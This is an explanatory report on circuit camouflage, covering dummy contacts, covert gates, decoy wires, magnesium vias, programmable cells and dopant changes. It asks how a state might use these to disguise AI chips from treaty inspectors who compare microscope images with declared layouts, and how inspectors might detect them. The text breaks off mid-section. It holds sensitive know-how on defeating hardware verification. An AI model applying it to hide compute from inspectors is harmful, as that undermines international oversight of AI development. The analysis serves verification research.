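# Camouflaged cells, dummy structures and layout obfuscation as obstacles to image-based chip analysis

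## What do images of a chip show, and what can they miss?

Circuit camouflage is a way of building a computer chip so that pictures of its insides do not reveal what it computes. Chip makers developed it to counter piracy. A rival who buys a chip can strip it down layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and work out the circuit from the pictures. Pictures of a camouflaged chip may be sharp and complete, but the rival derives the wrong circuit from them because some of the parts do not do what their shape suggests.

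The same methods could matter to governments. Some proposals for AI treaties call for inspectors to check chips, and one way to do this is to photograph a chip and compare the images with the design file its maker provided. A state that wanted to cheat might use anti-piracy methods to disguise an AI chip as something else. How well this would work depends on what a microscope can detect, and therefore on how the chip is built.

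### The parts of a chip

A chip begins as a slice of silicon. Manufacturers dope it by adding small amounts of other elements to chosen regions, which changes how those regions conduct. Boron makes p-type silicon and arsenic makes n-type. Doping greatly changes a region's electrical behaviour but hardly alters its shape.

A transistor is a switch. It has two doped regions, the source and the drain, and a conducting strip, the gate, which lies across the gap between them. The voltage on the gate controls whether current can cross. Doping helps set the threshold voltage, which is the gate voltage at which the transistor switches on. Engineers use both n-channel transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, and p-channel transistors, which conduct when it is low.

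Logic gates (a second meaning of "gate") combine p-channel and n-channel transistors. *Digital circuit with transistor geometry and channel stops providing camouflage*, a 1990s patent by Baukus, Chow and Clark, gives a textbook example. In a three-input NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when every input is 0, three p-channel transistors sit in series between the power supply and the output, and three n-channel transistors sit in parallel between the output and ground. The function depends on how the transistors are connected, so the same six make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when every input is 1, if the p-channel transistors are in parallel and the n-channel ones are in series.

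Most of those connections are metal. Several layers of metal wiring, often ten or more in a modern chip, sit above the transistors, separated by insulation. Vertical plugs called contacts join the transistors to the lowest metal layer, and similar plugs called vias join each metal layer to the next.

Design software assembles a chip's millions of logic gates from standard cells, which are pre-drawn blocks that each perform one small function, such as a NAND gate. The foundry that manufactures the chip offers a library of these cells, and the software places copies of them in rows and wires them together. Filler cells, which contain no logic, fill the gaps in the rows. The finished layout goes to the foundry as a file, usually in GDSII format, that records the shapes on every layer, including the regions to dope.

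Microscope images show the shapes of a chip's structures well, but they can miss how the silicon is doped and whether each vertical plug conducts. The circuit's function also depends on these two properties, and most camouflage exploits them.

### From chip to netlist

The analyst's goal is a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, including 87 on getting from chip to netlist. It divides that step into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching, recognition and netlist extraction.

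Analysts first remove the package, which is usually plastic, usually by dissolving it in acid. They then often cut through one chip to see the thickness and material of each layer in cross-section. Next comes delayering, which destroys the chip. The analyst polishes, etches or mills away one layer, photographs what lies beneath, and repeats. The surface has to stay flat, and stopping too late damages the next layer.

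Dummy contacts and dummy vias can be hard to detect as an analyst etches down through the chip. *Spear and Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a dummy contact as a plug that has a gap in the middle but looks identical from above to one that conducts. The lowest contacts are almost eaten away by the time the etching reaches them, so a broken plug there could be camouflage or damage the analyst caused.

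There is another way in. Instead of removing the wiring from the top, an analyst can thin the silicon from behind and arrive at the transistors first, with the metal still in place. Vickers, Freeman and Leslie (2023), in *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy*, show an image of a commercial chip with features below 10 nanometres, prepared from the back, in which the individual fins of the transistors are visible. (In a FinFET, the kind of transistor that manufacturers adopted around 2012, the channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin.)

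The standard imaging instrument is the scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over the surface and records the electrons that come back. Some are backscattered electrons, which come from the beam and bounce off with much of their energy. Analysts prefer these for the wiring because metal stands out clearly from insulation. Others are secondary electrons, which the beam knocks out of the sample. They leave slowly, come from near the surface and show fine relief, so analysts use them for transistor gates. A fast beam goes deeper and returns information from buried layers, but Shakya, Shen and colleagues note in *Covert Gates* that it also obscures the faint signal from layers a few nanometres thick. For imaging doping, they cite advice to keep the beam below 5,000 electronvolts.

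Images can miss changes made only to a cell's doping. Wang and colleagues note that such a cell keeps exactly the same metal and polysilicon (the usual gate material in older processes) as the ordinary library cell. An SEM set up to photograph wires and gates therefore shows no difference between the two. According to Shakya and colleagues, telling doped regions and gates apart in the transistor layers is the most challenging part of the whole job, even when nobody has tried to hide anything, because the materials are so alike.

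One SEM image covers only a tiny patch of a chip, and a single layer can take up to 1,000 images, according to Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*. Software aligns the images along their overlapping edges to form a mosaic of the layer, then stacks the mosaics so that each via lines up with the wires above and below it. Camouflage has little effect on this process, but a misplaced image can make a wire look cut or two wires look joined.

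Standard cells make a chip easier to analyze because the same designs recur many times. Software outlines the wires, vias and transistor gates, then groups the cells that look the same. Baukus and colleagues point out that in an array of 100,000 cells of 100 types, a reverse engineer has to understand only the 100 types. Camouflaged cells make this grouping unreliable. If a cell looks like the library's AND gate but computes something else, the software labels it AND, and nothing in the images indicates that the label may be wrong.

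Finally, the analyst traces each wire from cell to cell, through every via, and writes out the netlist. If a dummy via was not recognised as a dummy during delayering, the netlist will include a connection that does not exist in the chip. Hepp and colleagues note that if cell recognition has failed altogether, the analyst can identify individual transistors and rebuild the gates from them, although this is slower.

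In *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues (2019) distinguish structural obfuscation, such as scattered placement, irregular routing and dummy wires, from physical obfuscation, such as altered doping and hidden breaks. The analyst can still recover the complete netlist from a structurally obfuscated chip but struggles to understand it. Vijayakumar and colleagues expect that an analyst with enough time and money will usually succeed. Physical obfuscation is a more serious obstacle because the recovered netlist does not correspond unambiguously to the chip's actual logic.

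Images of a chip are imperfect even when its designers haven't tried to hide anything. Karadağ and colleagues report that routine causes of error include dust, residue from uneven milling and layers worn through, and conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip and some correction by hand. They also found that published work lags far behind manufacturing. Most papers that disclose their process cover generations from 180 down to 28 nanometres. Four cover FinFETs, and none cover the gate-all-around transistors that have begun to replace them. Leading AI chips use FinFET processes, so most of the public evidence comes from chips that are older and coarser than they are.

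The academic record does not show what the best laboratories can do. Vijayakumar and colleagues report that commercial firms were selling an analysis of the design rules of Intel's 22-nanometre FinFET process for $16,000. The image in Vickers and colleagues' paper comes from an equipment maker. A well-funded inspectorate would probably do better than the academic record suggests, though nobody has published a figure for how much better.

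### Seeing a missing connection

An SEM image can carry electrical information as well as show shape. Secondary electrons leave the sample with less than 50 electronvolts, so a small voltage on the surface is enough to hold some of them back. The beam creates such voltages by adding charge to whatever it hits or removing charge from it.

An electron-beam image can show a difference between metal plugs that have the same shape from above. Suppose the analyst has polished a chip down to a row of such plugs. One plug has a path to ground through the silicon below, so charge drains off it and its voltage stays near zero. Its secondary electrons escape to the detector, which makes it look bright. The next plug has a gap halfway down. Under a typical low-energy beam, more electrons leave this plug than arrive, so it becomes positive, pulls the slow electrons back and looks dark. Other beam settings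 can reverse the pattern.

This is called passive voltage contrast because the chip is unpowered during imaging. Vickers and colleagues describe the active version, in which the chip is running and the microscope tracks signals switching as fast as 2 gigahertz. Doping also affects passive contrast, because dopants directly shift the surface voltage of silicon and the type of doped region under a plug influences how easily charge drains away.

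Passive voltage contrast therefore threatens both of the main hiding places, but it has limits. The analyst has to stop delayering at a depth where the top of the plug is exposed and its lower end is still intact. Even a genuine plug that leads to a transistor gate sits on insulation and has no good path to ground, so a gap in it may change the brightness very little. The brightness also depends on the whole path beneath a plug, so the analyst needs to know what a normal plug in that position looks like.

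Vijayakumar and colleagues list passive voltage contrast as a low-cost technique. Yet in their ranking of possible attackers' abilities, they put telling real vias from fake ones at the top and detecting dopant changes second. They treat the ability to get a reliable answer from this ordinary equipment as rare.

### An anti-piracy business

In the 1980s a copier could photograph a chip's layout and manufacture the chip from the photograph. In *Circuit to prevent pirating of an MOS circuit*, a patent owned by the chip maker Standard Microsystems, Pechar notes that one known defence was an opaque coating, which a copier could dissolve. He instead placed a decoy next to the real circuit. The decoy looked like an inverter, a two-transistor circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. In the chips of that period, one transistor of an inverter normally received an extra dose of dopant that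 kept it switched on. Pechar gave the dose to the other transistor, which fixed the output at 0, and the real circuit worked only while that output stayed at 0. A copier would see an inverter and build a normal one, whose output would sometimes rise to 1, and the copied chip would fail for no visible reason.

The European Patent Office's *System and method for securing integrated circuits from unauthorized copying* (1994), a patent with a priority date of September 1987, cites Pechar's circuit as the existing art and likewise adds disguised elements that make a copy malfunction.

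Baukus, Chow and Clark, at Hughes, went further and disguised the working logic itself. They laid out every transistor of a given type identically, in one uniform array with no visible borders between cells, and gave every cell the same pattern of doped connections. Doped barriers about half a micrometre across, close to the wavelength of visible light, then cut the connections that a particular cell did not need. The cells were larger and slower than normal ones, and the inventors suggested protecting only the important part of a chip. The European version of the patent, *Camouflaged digital circuit with transistor geometry and channel stops* (Baukus, 2009), gives a priority date of 22 September 1995.

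Two of the three Hughes inventors later worked at SypherMedia, a Californian company. *Building block for a secure CMOS logic cell library*, a May 2010 patent application by Cocchi, Baukus and colleagues, describes a whole cell library whose different gates look identical under optical and electron microscopes. NYU Abu Dhabi's *IC Camouflaging* credits SypherMedia with developing the technology. When the French firm Inside Secure (2017) bought SypherMedia for up to $10 million, it listed 45 US patents and named pay television and printer ink cartridges as established markets. Inside Secure's catalogue entry, *Circuit Camouflage Technology*, offered the library down to 28 nanometres, with a 14-nanometre FinFET project under way. Inside Secure later renamed itself Verimatrix, and Rambus (2019) bought its chip-design business, including the camouflage technology, for $45 million at closing.

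The product is still on sale. Rambus' *Circuit Camouflage Technology* describes look-alike cells that yield an incorrect netlist, usually custom-made for each customer so that breaking one chip reveals nothing about the next. Rambus says the techniques suit any standard chip process and have been used for over 20 years. These are a seller's claims, presented without test results. Still, the history shows that camouflage is a commercial product that fits into normal chip design, and that a state would not have to invent it.

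### Extraction and comparison

A pirate typically has the chip but no design file, so they have to recover the unknown circuit from images. This task is called extraction, and camouflage was designed to defeat it. A treaty inspector might also have a declared layout, the file that the inspected party says the chip was made from. The inspector's task is then comparison, which means checking whether the images match the file at each place on the chip.

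Comparing a chip's images with its design file is much easier in most respects than reverse engineering the chip. Vijayakumar and colleagues rank reverse engineers' goals by difficulty, and recovering the full GDSII file is the hardest and most valuable. An inspector already has that file, so they don't need to reconstruct a cell library or work out what any cell computes, and they can use the file to predict what each image should look like. Karadağ and colleagues describe researchers generating artificial chip images from GDSII files, labelled with the correct answers, to train their recognition software.

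But comparison can test only what the images resolve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a two-input NAND cell that doping alone turns into an inverter: some of its transistors are permanently on or permanently off, and its wiring and gates are unchanged. Say the file declares a NAND gate. The picture shows a NAND gate, the two agree, and the chip contains an inverter. The file does specify the doping, but that helps only if the inspector has an image that shows doping. (Even changes to the drawn shapes sometimes get through, at rates that experimenters have measured.)

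The declared layout could also make an inspector less careful. During extraction, an analyst who knows that a cell is ambiguous leaves its function as an open question. During comparison, the declared layout lists a function for that cell, and the inspector may score a match even though the image fits two other functions equally well. That inspector is relying on the inspected party's declaration, because the image cannot show which function is correct.

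### Who is trusted

Nearly all of the research on camouflage assumes a commercial dispute, and its results depend on who is hiding what from whom.

| Setting | Designer | Foundry | Who examines the chip | What the examiner holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial camouflage | Trusted | Trusted | A buyer who may want to copy it | The chip, and usually a working copy |
| Outsourced manufacturing | Trusted | Not trusted | The designer, looking for tampering | The chip and the designer's own layout |
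| Treaty inspection | May answer to the inspected state | May answer to the inspected state | An inspector | The chip and a layout from the inspected party |

Shakya and colleagues point out that camouflage cannot protect a commercial design from the foundry, which holds the mask information it needs to make the camouflaged cells. Their own version needs three extra masks (the stencils that define each layer), which no foundry could overlook. In *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu count this dependence on the foundry among the weaknesses of camouflage. They also describe the standard assumption that the analyst can pick out the camouflaged cells and list the functions each could perform, and needs only to find out which one is real.

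Designers who distrust their foundry can instead lock the circuit with a secret key that someone they trust loads after manufacture, or have one factory make the transistors and a trusted one add the wiring. They can also image a sample of the finished chips and compare the images with their own design file to look for a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that adds, removes or weakens a function. The file is a trustworthy reference in this case because the designer wrote it and has no reason to falsify it.

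A treaty inspector cannot rely on either party. Having to depend on the foundry is a drawback in commerce, but it matters little to a state that can give its foundry orders. The inspector also may not know the camouflage scheme or which cells to suspect. But the state has a harder task than the pay-television company did. The company succeeded if a pirate extracted a wrong netlist, even an obviously nonsensical one, whereas the state must ensure that the inspector's pictures match one specific file that describes a believable chip.

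Comparing images of a chip with its layout file cannot expose a backdoor that is in the file itself. Suppose the declared layout contains a small block of logic that lifts a limit on the chip's use when a certain number arrives at its inputs. If the foundry manufactures the block exactly as drawn, with ordinary cells and no dummy vias, every image will match the file. A microscope with perfect resolution would only confirm the match more firmly.

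Commercial designers face a milder form of the same difficulty when they buy circuit blocks from other companies. Hepp and colleagues list third-party suppliers and designers as possible attackers, alongside foundries and end customers. Finding a backdoor of this kind requires studying the declared design itself. Software can derive a netlist from the layout file, so the analyst doesn't need a microscope. The analyst then has to split the netlist into blocks, find the data paths and control logic, and decide what each piece is for. Hepp and colleagues describe this as exploratory work that follows no fixed sequence and depends heavily on the target.

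## How do camouflaged gates and decoy wires mislead an analyst?

Camouflage hides a circuit's function from anyone imaging the chip, usually by breaking a connection at a point where the break does not show in microscope images. A break inside a logic gate makes the gate compute a different function from the one it appears to compute, while a break in the wiring stops a signal from reaching the gate it appears to feed.

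### One layout, three gates

In 2013, Rajendran and colleagues drew the best-known camouflaged cell, a single layout that can work as a NAND gate, a NOR gate or an XOR gate (whose output is 1 only when its two inputs differ). Wang and colleagues reproduce the drawing, which has 19 contacts. Some are solid tungsten plugs. The others include a thin film of silicon dioxide, an insulator, so they carry no current. The gate's function depends on which contacts conduct.

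The camouflaged cell has the same 19 contacts whether it works as a NAND, NOR or XOR gate, so the three versions look the same from above. They differ in how many contacts conduct: eight in the NAND version, seven in the NOR version and twelve in the XOR version. An analyst who recognises the cell can list its three possible functions but has to leave the actual function unresolved in the netlist.

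Each camouflaged cell that could have any of three functions triples the number of circuits that the chip might contain. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* illustrates this with two such cells, which leave nine combinations. With k cells there are 3^k candidate circuits, so 20 cells leave about 3.5 billion.

This number overstates the problem for anyone who can examine individual contacts. In Wang and colleagues' table, contacts 2 and 4 are enough to identify the cell. Both conduct in a NAND, only contact 2 in a NOR, and only contact 4 in an XOR. So 40 reliable readings would identify all 20 cells, and the remaining contacts would provide a check, because any two versions differ in at least seven places. An analyst with a working copy of the chip can also deduce the hidden functions from its behaviour, within minutes according to *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015).

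Shakya and colleagues report that the cell takes four times the area of an ordinary NAND gate, uses 5.5 times the power and has 1.6 times the delay. These figures are high because one layout has to hold the parts for three different gates. If a designer replaces 5% of the gates in a circuit made entirely of NAND gates, the logic takes up 15% more area and uses about 23% more power. The cell also cannot replace every kind of gate. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) reports that, in six standard benchmark circuits, an average of only about a third of the gates had a function the cell could perform.

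Wang and colleagues describe a cell with less overhead than the three-function one. It has just two contacts and is either an inverter or a buffer (a gate that repeats its input). They also describe a cell that hides more than the three-function one but has more overhead. It can perform any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. It contains four internal wires, each with one contact to the power supply and one to ground, and only one of the two conducts. The four wires therefore hold four fixed values, and the two inputs select which value appears at the output. The values 1, 1, 1 and 0 make a NAND gate.

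Ali, Hossain and Hossain (2021), in *Area efficient camouflaging technique for securing IC reverse engineering*, tried to save space by starting from ordinary NAND and NOR cells. They rerouted the wiring over two metal layers so that the cells differed only in the positions of their vias. They acknowledged that an analyst who locates the vias precisely can still tell the cells apart, so they also added dummy contacts.

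A camouflaged cell like Rajendran's protects a commercial design even if the analyst spots it at once. It would be less useful to a treaty violator, because its 19 contacts are more than twice as many as a working NAND gate uses. If the declared layout shows all 19, the inspector can ask what the extra ones are for, and if it shows an ordinary NAND gate, the images will not match the layout.

### Inputs that do nothing

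Shakya and colleagues designed covert gates to avoid drawing an analyst's attention. A covert gate looks like an ordinary library cell, but at least one of its inputs has no effect on its output.

In a NOR cell with inputs A and B, the p-channel transistors are in series and the n-channel ones in parallel, and each input controls one of each. A designer can replace B's p-channel transistor with one that is always on, which acts as a wire, and B's n-channel transistor with one that is always off, which acts as a gap. Only A's transistors still switch, so the cell is now an inverter. The image still shows a two-input NOR gate with a signal wire running to B, so the analyst writes NOR in the netlist.

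The manufacturer makes the always-on transistor by adding a heavily doped layer, a few nanometres deep, between the source and the drain. The layer has the same doping type as both, so current can cross whatever the gate voltage is. The always-off transistor has dummy contacts on its gate and source, so the input signal never reaches the gate and the transistor has no connection to the power supply or ground. Its drain keeps a real contact because the working transistor beside it shares that contact.

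The wire leading to the dead input also has to look believable. Shakya and colleagues connected each dead input to a random signal from elsewhere in the circuit, but excluded signals that would appear to feed a gate's output straight back into its own input. Designers avoid such loops because they can make a circuit oscillate, so an analyst would notice one.

A covert NOR gate has about the same area, power use and delay as an ordinary NOR gate. The overhead comes from using a two-input gate where an inverter would do, and its size depends heavily on the inverter chosen for comparison. In simulations by Shakya and colleagues using 90-nanometre models, covert NAND and NOR gates took no more area than a standard-strength inverter and used less power, but were 34% and 82% slower, respectively. Stronger covert gates were faster than the smallest inverter available, but they took 67% more area,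 used about three times as much power when switching, and used 32 and 79 times as much when idle.

An analyst who meets Rajendran's cell knows where the gaps in the netlist are, but one who meets a covert gate can confidently record the wrong function. Once the analyst learns that a chip may contain covert gates, every gate with two or more inputs becomes suspect. A two-input gate could be genuine, or only one of its inputs might work, which makes three possibilities. A three-input gate has seven and a four-input gate has 15. One benchmark that Shakya and colleagues used, a tiny circuit by modern standards, has 1,782 two-input gates, 166 three-input gates and 98 four-input gates of the suspect types. Multiplying out the possibilities gives a number more than 1,100 digits long.

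Covert gates are the more worrying technique for a treaty inspector because they can pass a comparison with the declared layout. However, a covert gate can only appear to have more working inputs than it really has, not fewer.

### Real and dummy contacts under the microscope

Whether covert gates stay hidden depends on what an electron microscope can detect. The main evidence comes from their inventors, Shakya and colleagues, who made test structures with ordinary and always-on channels from 90 nanometres to 20 micrometres long. They saw no difference between the two types in images taken at beam energies from 800 to 15,000 electronvolts. They also saw no difference between solid gold contacts and gold contacts with a 10-nanometre layer of silicon dioxide in the middle.

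The test's gold contacts were simpler than the contacts in a real chip, which connect to silicon or metal wiring. These connections affect passive voltage contrast, so a dummy contact might stand out in a real chip even though it did not in the test.

In 2021, several of the same researchers ran a better test, reported in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier* (Farheen, Botero and colleagues). They made two kinds of real contact and a dummy counterpart for each, with varying connections to silicon and metal. The dummies matched the real contacts in height and diameter but contained a 17-nanometre insulating layer. A fifth structure was a real contact connected to a much smaller volume of conducting material. The team used beam energies from 1,000 to 25,000 electronvolts, held the beam on each pixel for 3 to 320 microseconds, and recorded both secondary and backscattered electrons.

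The lowest beam energy showed only the surface, where brightness seemed to depend on dirt left over from cleaning. The highest energy quickly charged the sample and spoiled the image. At energies in between, the fifth structure was clearly darker than the others in secondary-electron images, so voltage contrast was working. But the brightness of the real contacts overlapped heavily with that of the dummies. Farheen and colleagues think charge leaked across the 17-nanometre gap, making a broken contact look much like an intact one.

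This explanation suggests a limit on how well a designer can disguise a dummy contact. Shakya and colleagues model the gap as a capacitor with capacitance C = εWL/t, where W and L are the width and length of the contact, t is the thickness of the insulating film and ε is the film's permittivity. A dummy contact has to block fast signals, which cross a thinner film more easily because its capacitance is higher, so the designer has a reason to make the film thicker. But a thicker film should also leak less charge under the electron beam, which would make the dummy easier to see. Neither team measured how visibility changes with thickness.

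Farheen and colleagues also tried automatic classification. Their software cleaned up each image, isolated the contact and measured either its brightness pixel by pixel or its shape. It then compared these measurements with the averages for real contacts and for dummies. The team scored the results by AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The scores are less reassuring for the designer than the paper's conclusion that the difference between real and dummy contacts is insignificant. Using a standard distance measure on brightness, the software scored above 0.9 for one kind of dummy in seven of the eight secondary-electron settings, and 1.0 in one setting. The paper calls the 1.0 an outlier and notes that this group of contacts was much smaller than the other, which may have inflated the result. For the other kind of dummy, the same method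 scored between 0.63 and 0.79. A second method, which sorted contacts into two clusters without any prior information about them, was mostly close to chance and never got more than 74% right.

The experiment shows that dummy contacts are hard to pick out individually, but not that they are undetectable. A score of 0.75 is far too unreliable for recovering a whole netlist, which requires getting nearly every contact right. It could still help an inspector decide which contacts to examine more closely.

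A determined inspectorate could also use methods that Farheen and colleagues had not yet tried. They avoided deep learning because they had too few examples, and they assumed a reverse engineer would have the same problem. They expected deep learning to perform much better with enough data, which an inspectorate could get by manufacturing thousands of real and dummy contacts to train its software. The team also planned to try a helium-neon ion microscope, which they say usually gives better voltage contrast.

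The samples differed from commercial chips. They used gold, which is easy to deposit and does not oxidise, and they contained no working logic gates. Some contacts failed during manufacture. It is not known whether the overlap in brightness would persist with tungsten contacts at the dimensions of a current AI chip.

### Decoy wires and vias

A designer can also leave the gates unchanged and disguise the wiring. Several wires run to each gate input through separate vias, but only one makes a working connection. The analyst may identify every gate correctly and still not know which signals reach it.

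*Obfuscating the Interconnects* develops a decoy-wire scheme that can cover a whole chip. The first version had one decoy wire per input, which gave weak protection against an analyst with a working copy of the chip. Two decoys gave better protection but crowded the wiring, which made the chip slower and increased its power use. The final version gives each input four candidate wires, including one that always carries 0 and one that always carries 1. These two never switch, so they use almost no power. A two-input gate has 16 possible pairs of connections.

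Ordinary designs use constant wires sparingly, for example to set special registers, so an analyst who saw thousands might guess that they were all decoys and ignore them. The designers therefore made some of them necessary to the circuit. A NAND gate with one input fixed at 1 acts as an inverter, so they could replace inverters with NAND gates that need a constant, and similarly replace buffers with AND gates. In the tests they converted half of the inverters and buffers to gates of various types. In empty parts of the chip, they also added gates that look like normal logic but only supply a constant.

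Decoy wires have to be electrically believable too. A gate that drives many wires needs larger transistors than one that drives few. If the designer sized the transistors only for the real wires, an analyst could work out which wires were fake. The design software therefore sizes them as if the decoys were real loads, which adds to the cost.

The full scheme added an average of 33% to the area of 45-nanometre layouts, 25% to the power and 19% to the delay. The extra area is for wiring, since the decoys take up no space among the transistors. Hiding only part of a circuit adds much less to all three. In one set of seven circuits, hiding 20% of the connections added 2% to the area, 8% to the power and 9% to the delay. Hiding all of them added 28%, 31% and 23%.

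The table compares this with the overhead of disguising individual gates, including a cell whose function depends on its transistors' threshold voltages. The first four rows give the overhead for one gate, and the last row gives it for a complete circuit.

| Technique | Compared with | Area | Power | Delay | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy-contact cell (NAND, NOR or XOR) | Ordinary NAND | 4× | 5.5× | 1.6× | Shakya and colleagues, citing Rajendran and colleagues |
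| Threshold-voltage cell | Ordinary NAND | 7.3× | 9.2× | 6.6× | *Obfuscating the Interconnects*, citing a 65 nm chip |
| Covert NAND | Smallest inverter | 1.67× | 3.0× when switching | 0.44× | Shakya and colleagues, 90 nm simulation |
| Covert NOR | Smallest inverter | 1.67× | 2.9× when switching | 0.68× | Shakya and colleagues, 90 nm simulation |
| Decoy wires on every gate | Same circuit without decoys | 1.33× | 1.25× | 1.19× | *Obfuscating the Interconnects*, 45 nm layouts |

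These figures give a rough idea of which techniques add little overhead, but they come from older processes, and the overhead could be quite different on a current AI chip.

Wiring camouflage is practical for a state because the manufacturer can build the transistors in the normal way. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* proposes that a trusted factory make only the upper wiring, which is coarser and cheaper to produce. It cites a 28-nanometre trial in which Samsung split production between Austin and South Korea. A state without an advanced chip industry might buy wafers with finished transistors from abroad and add deceptive wiring at home.

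### Vias that change when exposed

These methods depend on dummy vias that an analyst cannot distinguish from real ones. Chen and colleagues proposed making the real vias from magnesium, which conducts, and the dummies from magnesium oxide, which does not. When an analyst removes the layers above, air reaches the magnesium and turns it into magnesium oxide, the same material as the dummies. According to *Obfuscating the Interconnects*, Chen and colleagues made samples in which the magnesium oxidised completely within a few minutes. Other researchers found that both materials dissolve quickly in fluids, which is a further obstacle because delayering often involves wet chemicals.

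Shakya and colleagues object that nobody had published images comparing freshly oxidised vias with deliberately oxidised ones, which might differ in texture or shape. They also question whether manufacturers could produce magnesium connections reliably and whether the connections would last. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* accepts that reverse engineering these vias might be possible but says that nobody had demonstrated it. Its results come from computer layouts, so they show the overhead of the decoy wires but don't test whether the vias stay hidden.

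Magnesium vias may be more useful to a company protecting its design than to a treaty violator. The company can let a pirate find magnesium as long as the pirate can't tell which vias made real connections. But if a chip's maker declared a standard copper process, an inspector who finds a magnesium via already has a discrepancy to investigate. A trace of magnesium would be weaker evidence, since manufacturers have also used it to help copper wiring bond.

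### Gates programmed after manufacture

The physical structure of some camouflaged cells does not determine their function. *ProCamo* (Kim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a cell that can act as an inverter or as a NAND, NOR or XNOR (inverted XOR) gate, and that also supplies the inverse of each output. The user chooses the function by loading an eight-bit code after the chip leaves the factory.

The cell has two sides that compete to pull their voltage down. The code selects an n-channel or a p-channel transistor to carry the current in each of eight paths. The n-channel transistors pull harder, so the code determines which side wins for each combination of inputs. With the wrong code, the cell gives the right output for some inputs, the opposite for others and unpredictable results for the rest.

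Kim and colleagues laid out the cell for a 28-nanometre process and found that it took 67% less area than an earlier design that users could also program after manufacture. They designed a complete module for AES, a standard encryption method, and checked it in simulation. The cell works with ordinary design software, so a designer could use it in large blocks of logic.

Such cells would defeat a comparison of images with a layout file. The chip could match the file and still perform a different function from the one its maker declared, because neither the images nor the file contains the code. But an inspector could notice the programmable cells in the file, and would then know to ask for the code and check what the chip does with it loaded.

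### Structures that are meant to do nothing

Chips without obfuscation also contain many parts that perform no logic. Manufacturers polish each layer flat before adding the next, and areas with little metal wear down differently from areas with a lot. Design software therefore fills the sparse areas with small pieces of metal that connect to nothing. Filler cells keep the power rails continuous between logic cells. Designers may also include spare gates so that they can fix a late mistake by changing only the wiring.

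An inspector therefore cannot treat a non-functional structure as evidence of cheating. It is more useful to check whether the structure does what the declared layout indicates. A floating piece of metal is legitimate if the layout file shows it as fill. A via that the file shows as a connection should conduct, and if it does not, it is either a manufacturing defect or a deliberate break. Defects should be scattered at random and will often make the chip fail its tests, so the same break in the same place on several working chips would be much harder to explain as an accident.

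A cheater could also try to pass off working parts as filler, relying on the inspector to ignore anything labelled as inactive. NYU Abu Dhabi lists filler cells, dummy contacts and programmable cells as means of camouflage. Vijayakumar and colleagues describe a related method they call stealthy signalling, in which structures exchange signals without appearing to, for example through cross-talk, where a signal on one wire disturbs another wire it does not touch. An inspector who skips the fill would miss this, but chips contain so much fill that checking all of it is laborious.

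### Ways to find the break

Cutting through a suspect contact is the most direct test. A focused ion beam, which mills away material at a precise spot, can open the side of the contact so that a microscope shows any insulating film inside. The test works on dummy contacts, the always-off half of a covert gate and ordinary dummy vias. Shakya and colleagues argue that it is impractical against covert gates because an analyst would have to cut into every gate on the chip, which would take far too long.

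This argument holds for a pirate, who needs the whole netlist, but an inspector may need only one clear example of an undeclared break. A modest number of cuts at random locations would probably find one if a state has disguised a large share of a chip's gates, but would probably miss them if it has disguised only a few important gates.

Voltage contrast is much faster because one image covers many contacts, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* argued, without testing the idea, that it might reveal dummy contacts. Farheen and colleagues tested it and found overlap between real and dummy contacts in their results, which counts against relying on it alone, at least for thin gaps. It may be most useful for choosing where to cut.

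Material analysis, which identifies the chemical elements present, is the most promising test for magnesium vias. It can reveal an undeclared material even after the magnesium has oxidised, though it may not show which vias originally conducted. Cutting and imaging a via in a vacuum, before air reaches it, might preserve the difference between conducting and non-conducting vias. Material analysis is less helpful for detecting a dummy contact from above, because metal covers the insulating film.

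Electrical probing tests what a gate does, regardless of how it looks. It requires a working chip, so it has to be done before delayering. In laser voltage probing, the analyst shines a laser on individual transistors and detects their switching from the reflected light. To check for a covert NOR gate, the analyst holds input A at 0 and switches input B. The output of a genuine NOR gate changes each time, while the output of the disguised inverter stays at 1. The same approach can identify Rajendran's cell or a programmable one with its code loaded, and it can show which of several wires controls a gate. Like cutting, it is slow, because the analyst has to bring the right signals to each gate and observe it separately.

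## Can changes in doping be hidden from a microscope?

A change in doping alters only which impurity atoms lie in a small patch of silicon, so an analyst can't find it by cutting the chip open and looking for a gap, as they can with a dummy contact. In 2013 one group argued that inspectors would almost certainly miss such a change, but a year later another group made the doping visible in an old and fairly coarse chip. It is still unclear whether anyone could do the same across a whole AI chip.

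### An inverter that always outputs 1

An inverter's p-channel transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and its n-channel transistor connects the output to ground when the input is 1. Each transistor sits in a well, a larger region doped with the opposite type to its source and drain. The p-channel transistor therefore has a p-type source and drain in an n-type well, which is connected to the power supply. The boundary between p-type and n-type silicon acts as a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. This normally keeps the source and drain electrically separate from the well.

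*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how changing the doping of an inverter can fix its output at 1, whatever the input. The p-channel transistor is given n-type doping, which connects its drain through the n-type well to the power supply. The source contact of the n-channel transistor is given p-type doping, which cuts the transistor's path to ground. The metal, the polysilicon, the wells and the outline of the doped area are all the same as in a working inverter.

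Similar changes can fix an output at 0, or weaken a transistor if the manufacturer dopes only part of its width. Becker and colleagues considered these changes practical for a foundry because a commercial camouflage product already used a very similar technique.

### A random-number generator with predictable output

A gate stuck at 1 would usually make a chip fail its factory tests, so Becker and colleagues needed a circuit in which stuck outputs would go unnoticed. They chose a design modelled on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Software uses random numbers to make encryption keys, so they have to be impossible to guess.

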